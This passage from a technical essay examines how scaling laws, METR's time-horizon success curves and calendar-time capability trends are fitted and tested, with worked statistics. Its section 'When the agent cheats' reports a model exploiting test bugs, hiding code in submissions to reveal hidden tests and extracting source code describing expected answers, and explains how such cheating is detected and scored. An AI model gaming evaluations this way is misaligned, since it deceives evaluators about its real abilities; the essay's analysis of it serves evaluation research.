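where $Q$ is the accuracy. They tested it on models with up to 17 billion weights and 350 billion tokens. Delphi instead used two regressions to forecast scores on tests of general knowledge, coding and mathematics, combining a law for compute with observed relations between models' results. A direct fit avoids passing errors from one regression to the next. Two steps make it easier to find out whether a bad forecast came from the loss or from the link between loss and score.

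The tests in this section apply to these formulas too, but rival forms are harder to distinguish using scores. Suppose accuracy rises from 40% to 50% with a tenfold increase in compute. The power law above predicts 59% after another tenfold increase and 67% after a hundredfold increase. A logistic curve in log compute predicts 60% and 69%. On a test with 500 questions, the standard error near 67% is about 2 percentage points, so even testing a model with 100 times the compute might not show which curve fits better. The two-parameter law also implies that accuracy eventually reaches 100%, which is impossible if some of the answer key is wrong.

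### How flexible should the formula be?

A rigid formula can fail everywhere, as the power law did in Feng and Frank's study, while a flexible one can fit well but extrapolate very badly. Wizwand's *Scaling-law extrapolation on Porian grid high-C (holdout)*, a table on a site that collects benchmark results, lists errors in log loss of 37.3 for a power law with two breaks and 0.1 for the Chinchilla formula. The first error means predictions were off by a factor of around $10^{16}$. The table appears to come from Bryant and Liu's comparison, but some of its other numbers differ from theirs, so the exact value is doubtful.

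The number of parameters doesn't explain such failures well, since a power law with two breaks has nine and Bryant and Liu's formula has eight. But their formula can't predict a loss above $L_0$, which is about 10.4 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. If the true loss is 3, it can overestimate log loss by at most 1.24. A broken power law has no such limit, and a badly placed break can make its predictions wrong by almost any amount. Known limits on the loss are therefore worth building into a formula, even if it then fits somewhat less well within the range of the data.

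Extra parameters can also make a fit worse when the optimiser can't find good values for them. The nine-parameter law in the *Skaling* comparison did worse than the five-parameter one even inside both grids. The paper tried several optimisers, including the law's original fitting procedure, without much improvement, and says that the difficulty of fitting may explain part of the result. That difficulty alone isn't a fair reason to reject a formula, but a developer who has to use the formula will face it too.

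Barkeshli and colleagues compromise by using the neural network only to interpolate between measured runs and find the best model size for each budget, then fitting simple power laws to those best sizes and losses. This lets the surface take almost any shape where there are data and keeps the extrapolation simple. The extrapolation can still be wrong, so the final power laws need all the tests above.

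The held-out test should usually decide whether to add a parameter. The coupling exponent is worth including if the ratio plot has the expected pattern and the coupled law predicts larger runs better at the extrapolation distance the developer needs. If the exponent only improves the fit inside the grid, the additive law is the safer choice for a forecast, with the coupled law's forecast kept as a plausible alternative. If the two forecasts lead to different budgets, a few runs at the unbalanced corners of the grid would be more useful than another comparison of AICc values.

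## Testing the success curve behind time-horizon estimates

A time horizon is a parameter of a fitted success curve, so errors in that curve carry over into the trend in time horizons over calendar time. The curve can be misspecified in most of the ways a scaling law can, and there are few long tasks to test it on.

### From passes and failures to a horizon

METR fits its curves to about 230 tasks from about 80 families of similar tasks. Of these, 66 are very short tasks from a set called SWAA and 157 come from HCAST, a set of longer tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The other five are long machine-learning problems from a set called RE-Bench. An agent typically attempts each task eight times. For each agent separately, METR finds the horizon $h$ and slope $s$ that maximise

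$$\sum_i w_i\,\big[S_i\log p(t_i) + (1-S_i)\log(1-p(t_i))\big], \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m_i}}$$

where $S_i$ is the share of attempts that succeed on task $i$ and $m_i$ is the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore has a total weight of 4 instead of 16. Setting the derivatives to zero gives two conditions:

$$\sum_i w_i\,(S_i - p(t_i)) = 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i\,(S_i - p(t_i))\log t_i = 0$$

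The first condition makes the curve's weighted average success rate equal the agent's, and the second makes the errors uncorrelated with log task length. Neither condition requires the curve to be accurate near $h$.

The confidence interval comes from the hierarchical bootstrap mentioned earlier, over families, tasks and attempts. METR recomputes the weights before each refit.

METR's early 2026 fit for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 50% horizon and attributes its width to the benchmark being nearly saturated. The 80% horizon equals $h\,(1/4)^{1/s}$, where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $s$ is the slope of the success curve, so the ratio of about 10.3 between the two horizons implies a slope of $\log 4/\log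 10.3 \approx 0.6$.

The 80% horizon comes from the same two parameters as the 50% horizon, so it isn't a separate measurement. METR's January note points out that, as a result, an agent that gets better at the tasks it usually fails can, oddly, end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

### Failures on very short tasks

The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on tasks much shorter than the horizon, but agents occasionally fail them. If the predicted chance of failure is 0.1%, one failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, compared with 0.7 for a failure on a task at the horizon. The fit reduces this penalty by flattening the whole curve.

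METR measured the effect by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to just over 2 hours, and the implied slope rose from 0.6 to about 0.9. The original and altered curves cross at a task length of about 5 hours, where both predict 63% success. A flatter curve through that point reaches 50% success at a longer task length and 80% at a shorter one.

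A hypothetical example with known true horizons shows when this matters. Suppose an agent fails 3% of attempts for reasons unrelated to task length, such as misreading the instructions, and its success rate on the rest follows a logistic curve with a slope of 1. It is tested on equal numbers of tasks lasting 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 minutes, with enough attempts to average out the noise. The table compares the true horizons of three such agents with the estimates from an ordinary logistic fit.

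| True 50% horizon | Fitted 50% horizon | True 80% horizon | Fitted 80% horizon | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 hours | 7.7 hours | 1.7 hours | 1.2 hours | 0.74 |
| 15 hours | 20 hours | 3.4 hours | 2.4 hours | 0.65 |
| 30 hours | 72 hours | 6.8 hours | 5.4 hours | 0.54 |

The longest tasks, which take 17 hours, keep the first agent's fitted 50% horizon close to the true one, and only its 80% horizon is badly wrong. The third agent succeeds more often than not even on the longest tasks, so its 50% horizon has to be extrapolated from a curve that failures on short tasks have flattened. The true horizon doubles from each row to the next, but the fitted one grows about 2.5-fold and then 3.7-fold. This is consistent with METR's finding that, of all the agents it tested, only Opus 4.6 had a much shorter 50% horizon when the short-task failures were removed.

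A mistake in METR's code had a similar effect. Until 3 March 2026, its fitting criterion included a penalty on the squared slope, which pulled every slope towards zero. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The penalty had made 50% horizons too short for weak agents, because most tasks are longer than their horizon, and 80% horizons too short for agents of all strengths. This was a fault in the fitting procedure rather than a misspecified curve, but the two are hard to tell apart from a plot of the fit alone.

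METR doesn't report horizons for 99% reliability because, according to its January note, they would require around 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, almost all free of errors. A smaller set couldn't establish that level, since even if an agent passes 300 independent tasks without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about $3/300$, or 1%. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every agent's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

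### Rival curves and a common slope

METR tested how much the logistic shape matters by fitting about a dozen alternatives. Some cap the success rate at 99.5% or replace the logistic with a curve that approaches 100% more slowly. Others minimise squared errors, which limits the influence of predictions near 0% or 100%. Still others use flexible methods such as monotone splines and local regression. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across the reasonable alternatives, and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Most gave a shorter 50% horizon than the standard fit, by up to 35%. Other agents' horizons generally changed less.

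METR compared the curves by leaving out one task family at a time, refitting, and predicting the agent's results on the missing tasks. Leaving out single tasks would have been too easy a test, since similar tasks would often remain in the data. A logistic curve with one slope for all agents predicted best, by both squared error and likelihood. Local regression, a Weibull survival curve (from reliability engineering) and most of the other logistic fits did about as well.

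The true curves probably don't all have the same slope. Assuming a common slope still improves predictions, because the data determine each agent's own slope so poorly that estimating it separately adds more error than it removes. For Opus 4.6, figures in METR's note imply that using the common slope lowers the 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 8 hours 20 minutes.

Two outside statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), confirmed the result in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They refitted the curves for 26 AI systems on METR's tasks and used five-fold cross-validation to score the predictions on 12 measures. The common-slope curve beat METR's standard fit on 11 of them, which makes it a good choice for an analyst who wants a single default. But cross-validation averages over the whole suite, and most of the tasks are much shorter than a frontier agent's horizon. So two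 curves can get nearly the same score and still cross 50% at quite different task lengths.

### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

All the logistic versions assume that difficulty rises in a straight line with the log of human time. Nguyen and Fithian relaxed this by letting the data choose the function $f$ in

$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = a_j - b\,f(\log_2 t)$$

where $a_j$ is the ability of agent $j$ and $f$ can bend but never decrease. METR had tried splines before, but fitted one per agent, which didn't beat the common-slope logistic. A shared $f$ uses the results of all 26 systems, so it partly answers an objection in METR's January note, that there are too few tasks to support more parameters.

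The fitted $f$ is close to linear over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 20-minute task in the suite is therefore not much harder for these agents than a 3-minute one. The 50% horizon solves $f(\log_2 h) = a_j/b$, so a small change in ability moves it by

$$\Delta\log_2 h = \frac{\Delta a_j}{b\,f'(\log_2 h)}$$

Where $f$ is a fifth as steep as usual, a given gain in ability raises the log horizon five times as much. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The flat stretch magnifies sampling errors in ability in the same way, so horizon estimates there are also the least certain.

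Nguyen and Fithian report better cross-validated scores with the bend than with the straight line, especially for agents whose horizons lie between 2 and 30 minutes. The bend may still come from the task suite rather than from AI, since the suite has only 228 tasks and those in this range could happen to be similar in difficulty.

### A few tasks in the critical range

In 2025, critics focused on how few tasks lay near the frontier. One counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long in the original suite, the range that the leading models' horizons were then moving through. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had succeeded on about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, but METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because the model failed all six tasks between two and four hours, which lowered the whole fitted curve.

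A rough calculation shows that 14 tasks alone give an imprecise estimate of the horizon. If an agent solves about half of them and each is either always or never solved, the success rate has a standard error of 13 percentage points. The logistic curve falls by $s/4$ per unit of log length at the horizon, so with a slope of 0.8, an error of 13 points shifts the horizon by a factor of nearly 2. A 95% interval extends nearly two standard errors on each side, so it would span a factor of nearly 4 either way. METR's intervals in 2025 were narrower, at about a factor of 2 either way, because the assumed logistic shape allows results on tasks of a minute or ten minutes to help locate a crossing at an hour.

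Another analyst avoided this dependence by using local linear regression, which estimated the success rate at each task length from tasks of similar length. Each agent's interval included every task length at which its success rate could plausibly be 50%. The intervals were somewhat wider, but the upward trend across agents was much the same. The critic accepted that the choice of curve mattered less than he had thought. He still worried that the few tasks in the range resembled what developers were training for, a problem that changing the curve can't fix.

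The critic also recovered much the same trend from each agent's overall accuracy, without looking at which tasks it had solved. This follows from the first of the two fitting conditions, which makes the horizon of an agent in the middle of the range depend mostly on its accuracy. Suppose task lengths are spread evenly on a log scale from 1 minute to 17 hours, or ten doublings. An agent that solves 60% of the tasks will have a horizon about six doublings above 1 minute, at 64 minutes, almost regardless of the curve's shape.

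The largest source of uncertainty in METR's estimates is still which tasks happen to be in the suite. METR (2026) moved to a larger suite in January 2026 and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. The new horizons were generally inside the old intervals, but this is only mildly reassuring because those intervals were wide. Dropping the 34 publicly available tasks is a stricter test. It changes most horizons by only 5% to 10%, but METR found that it cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

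Nearly all of that fall comes from RE-Bench, whose five tasks are all public. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of the time, while Opus 4.6 succeeded 100%, 100%, 86% and 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorised solutions. Opus 4.6 is also strong on other optimisation problems of this type. The scores may well be genuine, but a handful of tasks still moved the horizon by hours.

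### Errors in the human times

The curve treats each task's human time as exact. When no human timing is available, a researcher estimates the time instead, and 80% of these estimates are within a factor of about 4 of the true time, compared with a factor of about 3 for a single human timing. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of tasks with estimated times at 29%, and it is much higher among the longest tasks.

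These errors flatten the curve, just as errors in model size flatten a scaling law. Some tasks recorded as short are actually long, so the agent seems to fail easy tasks, which lowers the estimated 80% horizon. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times were overestimated. An agent that solves them appears to handle longer tasks than it can, which raises the estimated 50% horizon of the strongest agents.

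METR first tried capping every task at 8 hours, on the view that several recorded as longer probably take about that long. This lowered recent 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. It then used a more general method, SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate), which measures the effect of noise by adding more of it:

1. Estimate the noise already in the data. METR used a standard deviation of 1.05 in log length for researchers' estimates and $0.78/\sqrt{n}$ for tasks with $n$ successful human attempts.
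2. Add noise with $\lambda$ times that variance, refit the curve, and repeat for 200 simulated data sets at each of several values of $\lambda$.
3. Fit $h_\lambda/h_0 = e^{c\lambda}$ to the results, where $h_0$ is the horizon from the original data.
4. Set $\lambda = -1$, which corresponds to removing the existing noise. The corrected horizon is $h_0e^{-c}$.

The table shows the results for Opus 4.6. Except for the standard logistic, the uncorrected values are approximate because they were calculated backward from METR's corrected horizons and percentage changes.

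| Curve | 50% horizon | Corrected for noise | 80% horizon | Corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 70 min | 76 min |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 77 min | 85 min |
| Logistic, common slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 96 min | 90 min |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 68 min | 74 min |

After correction, the four 50% horizons lie within about an hour of each other. The common-slope estimate barely changes, perhaps because using a slope shared with other agents keeps Opus 4.6's curve from flattening. That stability is another reason to use the common slope. The agreement among the four horizons is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because all four corrections assume the same amount of noise in the same tasks. Using only the private tasks lowers the corrected horizons to 5.1–5.6 hours.

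The extrapolation is itself a parametric fit, and it extends beyond its data because nobody can simulate $\lambda = -1$. A 36% reduction at $\lambda = -1$ implies an average horizon of 18.8 hours at $\lambda = 1$. A straight line through 18.8 and 12 hours would give a corrected horizon of 5.3 hours instead of 7.6. In the simulations, adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. METR therefore puts the likely reduction for its standard curve at 25% to 40%, but can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

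METR averages the times of successful human attempts only, because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. But if someone gives up after five hours, the task may well take longer than that. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%. If this increase simply multiplied with the 36% reduction from the other correction, horizons would end up 6% to 18% below the original. An analyst who makes only one of the two corrections could end up further from the truth than by making neither.

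Neither correction deals with an error that affects all the timings. For example, top engineers would be faster than METR's contractors. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Such an error mostly cancels when the analyst compares agents, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that grows with task length would be an exception, and could arise if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people.

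### Tasks of equal length are not equally hard

METR's curve gives every one-hour task the same chance of success for a given agent. An independent statistician dropped this assumption in a Bayesian re-analysis posted in early 2026. The re-analysis used item response theory, which testing agencies use to estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together. Each task's difficulty depended on how long it takes humans and on a random component specific to that task. A one-standard-deviation increase in that component had the same effect on difficulty as multiplying the task's length by 4.7, so a one-hour task could easily be as hard for an AI as an average task that takes humans nearly five hours.

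The statistician then distinguished two 80% horizons. The typical horizon is the task length at which the agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for its length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a randomly chosen task of that length. At 50% the two horizons are equal because the effects of unusually hard and unusually easy tasks cancel out. At 80%, unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it, so the marginal horizon is shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical 80% horizon was 21 minutes and the marginal one was about 50 seconds, compared with METR's figure of 15 minutes.

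Suppose an agent always solves tasks below a certain difficulty and never solves harder ones. Its typical 80% horizon then equals its 50% horizon. With difficulties spread by a factor of 4.7 per standard deviation, its marginal 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of $4.7^{0.84} \approx 3.7$. The spread alone can't produce a much larger gap between the typical and marginal horizons, because the gap is smaller for a more erratic agent. The reported gap for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is about 26-fold, so something else must contribute. The re-analysis also let tasks differ in how sharply they separate strong agents from weak ones. A task that even strong agents sometimes fail lowers the marginal success rate at every length, and this probably accounts for much of the remaining gap.

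In the simplified case, a logistic curve with the same two marginal horizons has a slope of about 1.1, even though the agent isn't erratic at all. METR's slopes are mostly between 0.6 and 1, so they may largely reflect how mixed the tasks are. That would also explain why GPT-5 gets the same result on every attempt at most tasks near its horizon.

METR staff replied that their 80% horizon is closer to the marginal definition. The standard curve doesn't estimate each task's difficulty separately, so its slope reflects the variation between tasks. One of METR's statisticians had also built a Bayesian model, and its marginal 80% horizons for recent models were about twice as long as METR's published ones, rather than many times shorter. He suspected that the re-analysis had treated errors in the researchers' length estimates as real differences in difficulty, and noted that only about 5 of the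 30 longest tasks had human timings. The re-analysis's author agreed that the source of the times could explain the difference, but doubted that METR's 80% figure corresponds exactly to either definition.

METR's staff have the stronger argument. Nguyen and Fithian use the marginal definition of the horizon, which is the task length at which the expected success rate over tasks of that length equals the chosen level. A logistic curve fitted to all the attempts estimates that rate directly, although its shape may be wrong. The marginal horizon is also the one a user needs when delegating work without knowing which tasks will be hard. But two Bayesian models of similar data give marginal horizons on opposite sides of METR's figure, so an 80% horizon is even less reliable than its interval suggests.

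### When the agent cheats

The methods so far all assume that each run was correctly scored as a pass or fail. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

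| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates differ by a factor of at least 24, far more than the differences any of the rival curves produced. Suppose that on a group of long tasks an agent cheats on 50% of its attempts and, without cheating, solves 30% and fails 20%. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the analyst discards the attempts with cheating, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Only the first rule makes the curve cross 50% before it reaches these tasks.

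Each rule assumes something about what would have happened without the cheating. Counting cheating as failure is right if the agent cheats only when it can't solve the task. Discarding the cheating runs is right if cheating is unrelated to whether the agent could have succeeded, but even then it can remove the most useful evidence. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding left no data on several long tasks. Counting cheating as success measures how often the agent gets past the scorer, which is a poor guide to how much work it can do. METR's standard rule seems the most sensible for measuring demonstrated ability, but it can understate what a model could do if it didn't cheat.

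The bootstrap doesn't capture this uncertainty, because it resamples attempts that reviewers have already scored. METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing models. That judgement is reasonable for assessing risk, but using it as evidence for the trend would be circular, because METR based it partly on the trend.

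The success curve also depends on how reliably METR detects cheating. METR flags suspicious runs using keyword searches, language models and manual checks, and several people then review them. Undetected cheating is counted as success, probably most often on long tasks, where an honest solution is hardest.

### Longer and more open-ended tasks

METR updated its evaluations in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). The new tasks include some that take people far longer than any in the old suite and some that depend more on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays coverage by *MIT Technology Review*.

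Longer tasks address the main weakness in the Opus 4.6 fit. The old suite had no tasks over 30 hours, so there was little data to constrain the right-hand end of the curve. Adding tasks that a frontier agent usually fails would reduce the influence of failures on one-minute tasks on a horizon of many hours. The longer tasks will help less if most of their lengths have to be guessed because people rarely have time to attempt a task that takes weeks.

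The judgement tasks could make a single curve a poorer summary. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. If an agent reliably completes long coding tasks but fails design tasks of the same length, its combined success rate at that length depends mainly on the mix of tasks METR included. Adding design tasks would lower the horizon even if the agent hadn't changed. Separate curves for the two kinds of task would avoid this, although each would be fitted to fewer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing a plot of estimated difficulty against human time alongside the horizons. With a mixed suite, this would show whether the two kinds of task belong on one curve.

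## Testing the trend over calendar time

If log horizon rises linearly with release date, the doubling time is constant. A fit to only the recent models should then give the same doubling time as a fit to all of them, apart from noise. This check needs no new data and no rival formula, so it makes sense to run it first.

### Doubling times from three windows

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January release of the larger task suite, gives doubling times for the models that were state of the art at release. The table adds the yearly growth that each new figure implies.

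| Models released | Doubling time in days, old suite | Doubling time in days, new suite | Growth per year, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 (162 to 223) | 196.5 | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 (129 to 211) | 130.8 (107 to 161) | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 | 17-fold |

Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. By November 2026, the best horizon would be 19 hours at the growth rate since 2019, 37 hours at the rate since 2023 and 93 hours at the rate since 2024. These figures predate METR's March correction, but the correction changed little. Dror Poleg's chart, drawn from METR's later results file, shows a doubling time of about 188 days for all years and 129 days since 2023.

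On the new suite, the interval for models since 2023 excludes 196.5 days, which is evidence against a single line. On the old suite, 195.8 days falls well within the corresponding interval. Both intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of tasks, not from which models to include or where to start the window.

The check gave less reason for concern when METR first published the trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025, first version) excluded the very short SWAA tasks and found that the growth rate for 2023–2025 was within 11% of the rate for 2019–2025. Much of the evidence for a bend comes from models released since then.

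### Other reasons for a shorter doubling time

Changing the task suite can make the fitted trend steeper. When METR changed its suite, the estimated time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lowering early points and raising late ones steepens the line. The two fits also use different sets of models, with 17 on the old suite and 11 on the new. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

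The figure of 196.5 days also mixes results from two task suites. METR didn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new suite, so it combined their old horizons with the new ones. In the combined data, the first GPT-4's horizon drops by 0.6 doublings, while GPT-3.5's doesn't change. If the older models would also have scored lower on the new tasks, the early trend was steeper than it looks, and the bend is partly an artefact of combining the suites.

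A systematic error in the estimated lengths of long tasks without human timings would also distort the acceleration in 2025, a point METR credits to Tom Cunningham in its January note on limitations. From GPT-4o (5 minutes, May 2024) to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled six times in 560 days, or once every 93 days. If the long tasks were really half as long as METR thinks, and this halved Opus 4.5's horizon, the horizon would have doubled only five times, or once every 112 days.

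The starting date has a larger effect, as a few steps between well-known models show.

| Step on the new suite | Horizons in minutes | Days between releases | Days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 3.5 to 5 | 426 | About 830 |
| GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5 to 60 | 287 | 80 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | 60 to 320 | 273 | 113 |

A fit that starts at GPT-4o leaves out the preceding 14 months, when there was little progress. Starting at GPT-4 instead lengthens the doubling time from 93 days to 151. Choosing 2024 as the start because the points begin to climb there will make growth look faster, and with enough noise it would do so even if the underlying trend were steady.

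The dates of these windows can also be misreported. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post, gives doubling times of four months for 2024–25 and three months for 2025 alone. METR's table gives nearly the same doubling times, but for windows that start in 2023 and 2024. The post predicts a return to seven-month doublings by 2027, arguing that developers can't keep scaling up reinforcement learning so fast. Its forecast therefore depends on an explanation of the acceleration as well as on the fitted rate.

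### Testing for a break at an unknown date

In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow proposed a test for whether two periods share one regression line. Let $S_0$ be the sum of squared residuals from a single line through all $n$ points, and $S_1$ the sum when the trend may change at a given date. Then

$$F = \frac{(S_0 - S_1)/q}{S_1/(n-k)}$$

where $k$ is the number of parameters in the broken trend and $q$ the number it adds to the single line. Two separate lines have $k = 4$ and $q = 2$. If the lines must meet at the break, only the slope can change, so $k = 3$ and $q = 1$. With independent normal noise of constant size and no real break, $F$ follows an F distribution.

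That holds only if the analyst chose the date before seeing the data. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) points out that splitting the sample can never increase the sum of squared residuals. An analyst who tries every date and keeps the best one is bound to find some improvement.

The sup-F test, which Donald Andrews developed in 1993, corrects for the search over dates. It computes $F$ at every candidate date except those near the ends of the sample, and compares the largest value with a higher cutoff. For one changing coefficient and a large sample, with 15% of the sample excluded at each end, the 5% cutoff is about 8.7 instead of 3.84. Andrews's tables are for inputs that don't trend over time, so for a calendar trend it is safer to simulate the cutoff from the fitted straight line, as for a broken power law, and to repeat the whole search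 on each simulated data set.

A significant result still doesn't show that growth changed suddenly. The paper on temperature proves that if the true trend is a smooth curve, such as a quadratic, the probability that the test rejects a straight line approaches one as the sample grows. The test detects only that a single line is wrong, so an analyst who treats the best break date as the date of an event is assuming that the change was sudden.

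### Epoch's 90% acceleration

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

The analysis starts with 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025 and keeps only the 17 that set a new record. It fits two lines that must meet at a break date, testing 5,000 candidate dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the release dates. The best fit puts the break at 8 April 2024, with a slope of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after, a ratio of 1.85.

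Epoch compares this with a straight line by AIC, which is 43.6 for the broken trend and 48.8 for the line. From these numbers one can recover the F statistic. The broken trend has two more parameters, counting the break date, so its penalty is 4 points larger. Its fit must therefore be better by $5.2 + 4 = 9.2$ points before the penalty:

$$17\,\log\frac{S_0}{S_1} = 9.2, \qquad \frac{S_0}{S_1} \approx 1.72, \qquad F \approx 0.72 \times 14 \approx 10$$

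If Epoch had chosen April 2024 as the break date in advance, the 5% cutoff would be 4.6 and the p-value about 0.007. But Epoch searched a range of dates for the best fit. Hotelling's tube formula accounts for this by giving the probability that the best break in a continuous range would fit pure noise this well. For 17 evenly spaced points and Epoch's range of dates, the cutoff is a little over 9 and the p-value about 0.04, so the acceleration is still significant at the 5% level, but only narrowly.

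Epoch's own checks are weaker than they seem. In 2,000 data sets resampled from the 17 points, the broken trend had a better AIC than the straight line 90% of the time. But every resample comes from data that already contain the bend, so this result is little guide to how often a steady trend would produce such a bend by chance. Simulating data from the straight line would test that directly. Each resample also has only about 11 distinct points, and treating the duplicates as new evidence favours the more flexible model.

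The 90% bootstrap intervals are more useful. They run from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break, and from 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the slopes. The data therefore support an acceleration much more strongly than the specific estimate of a 90% increase in slope from April 2024.

Epoch AI says it didn't compare the broken trend with a smooth curve. With 17 data points, such a comparison could hardly have distinguished the two. Over evenly spaced dates, a bend at Epoch's date and a parabola have a correlation of 0.95 once a straight line is removed from each. Their forecasts still differ, with the broken trend rising 31 index points in the two years after the data end and the closest parabola rising about 41.

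### How much other series corroborate the break

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, also finds a break in April 2024, where the slope increases by a factor of 1.95. Its method counts an acceleration as detected only if the slope at least doubles, so this one falls just below the threshold. The matching date adds little evidence because the data largely overlap with Epoch's.

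METR's horizons are a more independent series, but analysts disagree about when the trend changed. Epoch dates the change to October 2024 and estimates it at 40%. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, another LessWrong post, places the change around February or March 2024. The post refits the trend repeatedly, each time leaving out a fifth of the points. The middle half of the break dates fell between February and May 2024, but 5% were at the start of 2023 or earlier. Because the refits share most of their data, the real uncertainty is larger than this spread.

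*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the two series could share a measurement artefact. Researchers design benchmarks around what current models can almost do, so one wave of new tests could bend both curves. The concern is reasonable, but nobody has shown that this happened in 2024.

Whether a trend shows a break can depend on the measure, even within a single experiment. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), 20 models directed machine-learning experiments that a fixed coding agent carried out. One measure is how much less computing time a model needs than a human expert to reach the same score. It doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0) after that. The other measure compares final scores regardless of computing time, and it doubled every 14.6 months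 throughout. If the pace of AI progress in general had changed in December 2025, we would expect some sign of it in both measures.

### A curved trend that looks straight

A straight line can pass every residual check and still forecast badly. Suppose the log (base 2) of the horizon follows $a + bt + ct^2$, with $c = 0.25$ per year squared, so the growth rate increases each year by 0.5 doublings per year. An analyst observes this trend evenly over $T = 2$ years, without noise, and fits a line.

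To find the residual, measure time from the middle of the window, $u = t - T/2$. Then

$$t^2 = u^2 + Tu + \frac{T^2}{4}$$

The last two terms are already a straight line, so the fit reproduces them exactly. By symmetry, the best line for $u^2$ is flat, at the average of $u^2$ over the window, $T^2/12$. The residual is therefore

$$c\left(u^2 - \frac{T^2}{12}\right) = c\left(t^2 - Tt + \frac{T^2}{6}\right)$$

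It is largest at the two ends, where it equals $cT^2/6 = 0.17$ doublings, or 12%. Individual horizons are uncertain by a factor of about 2 either way, so nobody would notice. Substituting $t = T + w$ gives the error $w$ years after the last observation:

$$c\left(w^2 + Tw + \frac{T^2}{6}\right)$$

| Years after the data end | Error in doublings | The line is too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
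| 0 | 0.17 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 15 |

Extending the window would help more than adding models. If the points scatter around the curve by 0.3 doublings, you would need about 130 models over two years to detect this curvature four times out of five. The curve's departure from a line grows with the square of the window, so about ten models would be enough with four years of data. But the same quadratic may not hold for all four years.

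As before, the fitted slope, here $b + cT$, equals the true growth rate at the middle of the window, so we can check whether steady curvature could explain METR's three doubling times. They correspond to 1.9, 2.8 and 4.1 doublings per year, in windows centered at about mid-2022, mid-2024 and the start of 2025. The rate rose by 0.9 over two years and then by 1.3 over about half a year, which a quadratic can't match because its growth rate rises at a constant pace. Either growth changed more abruptly in 2024 or the shortest window, which has the fewest points, overstates the recent rate.

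### Trajectories that agree about the past

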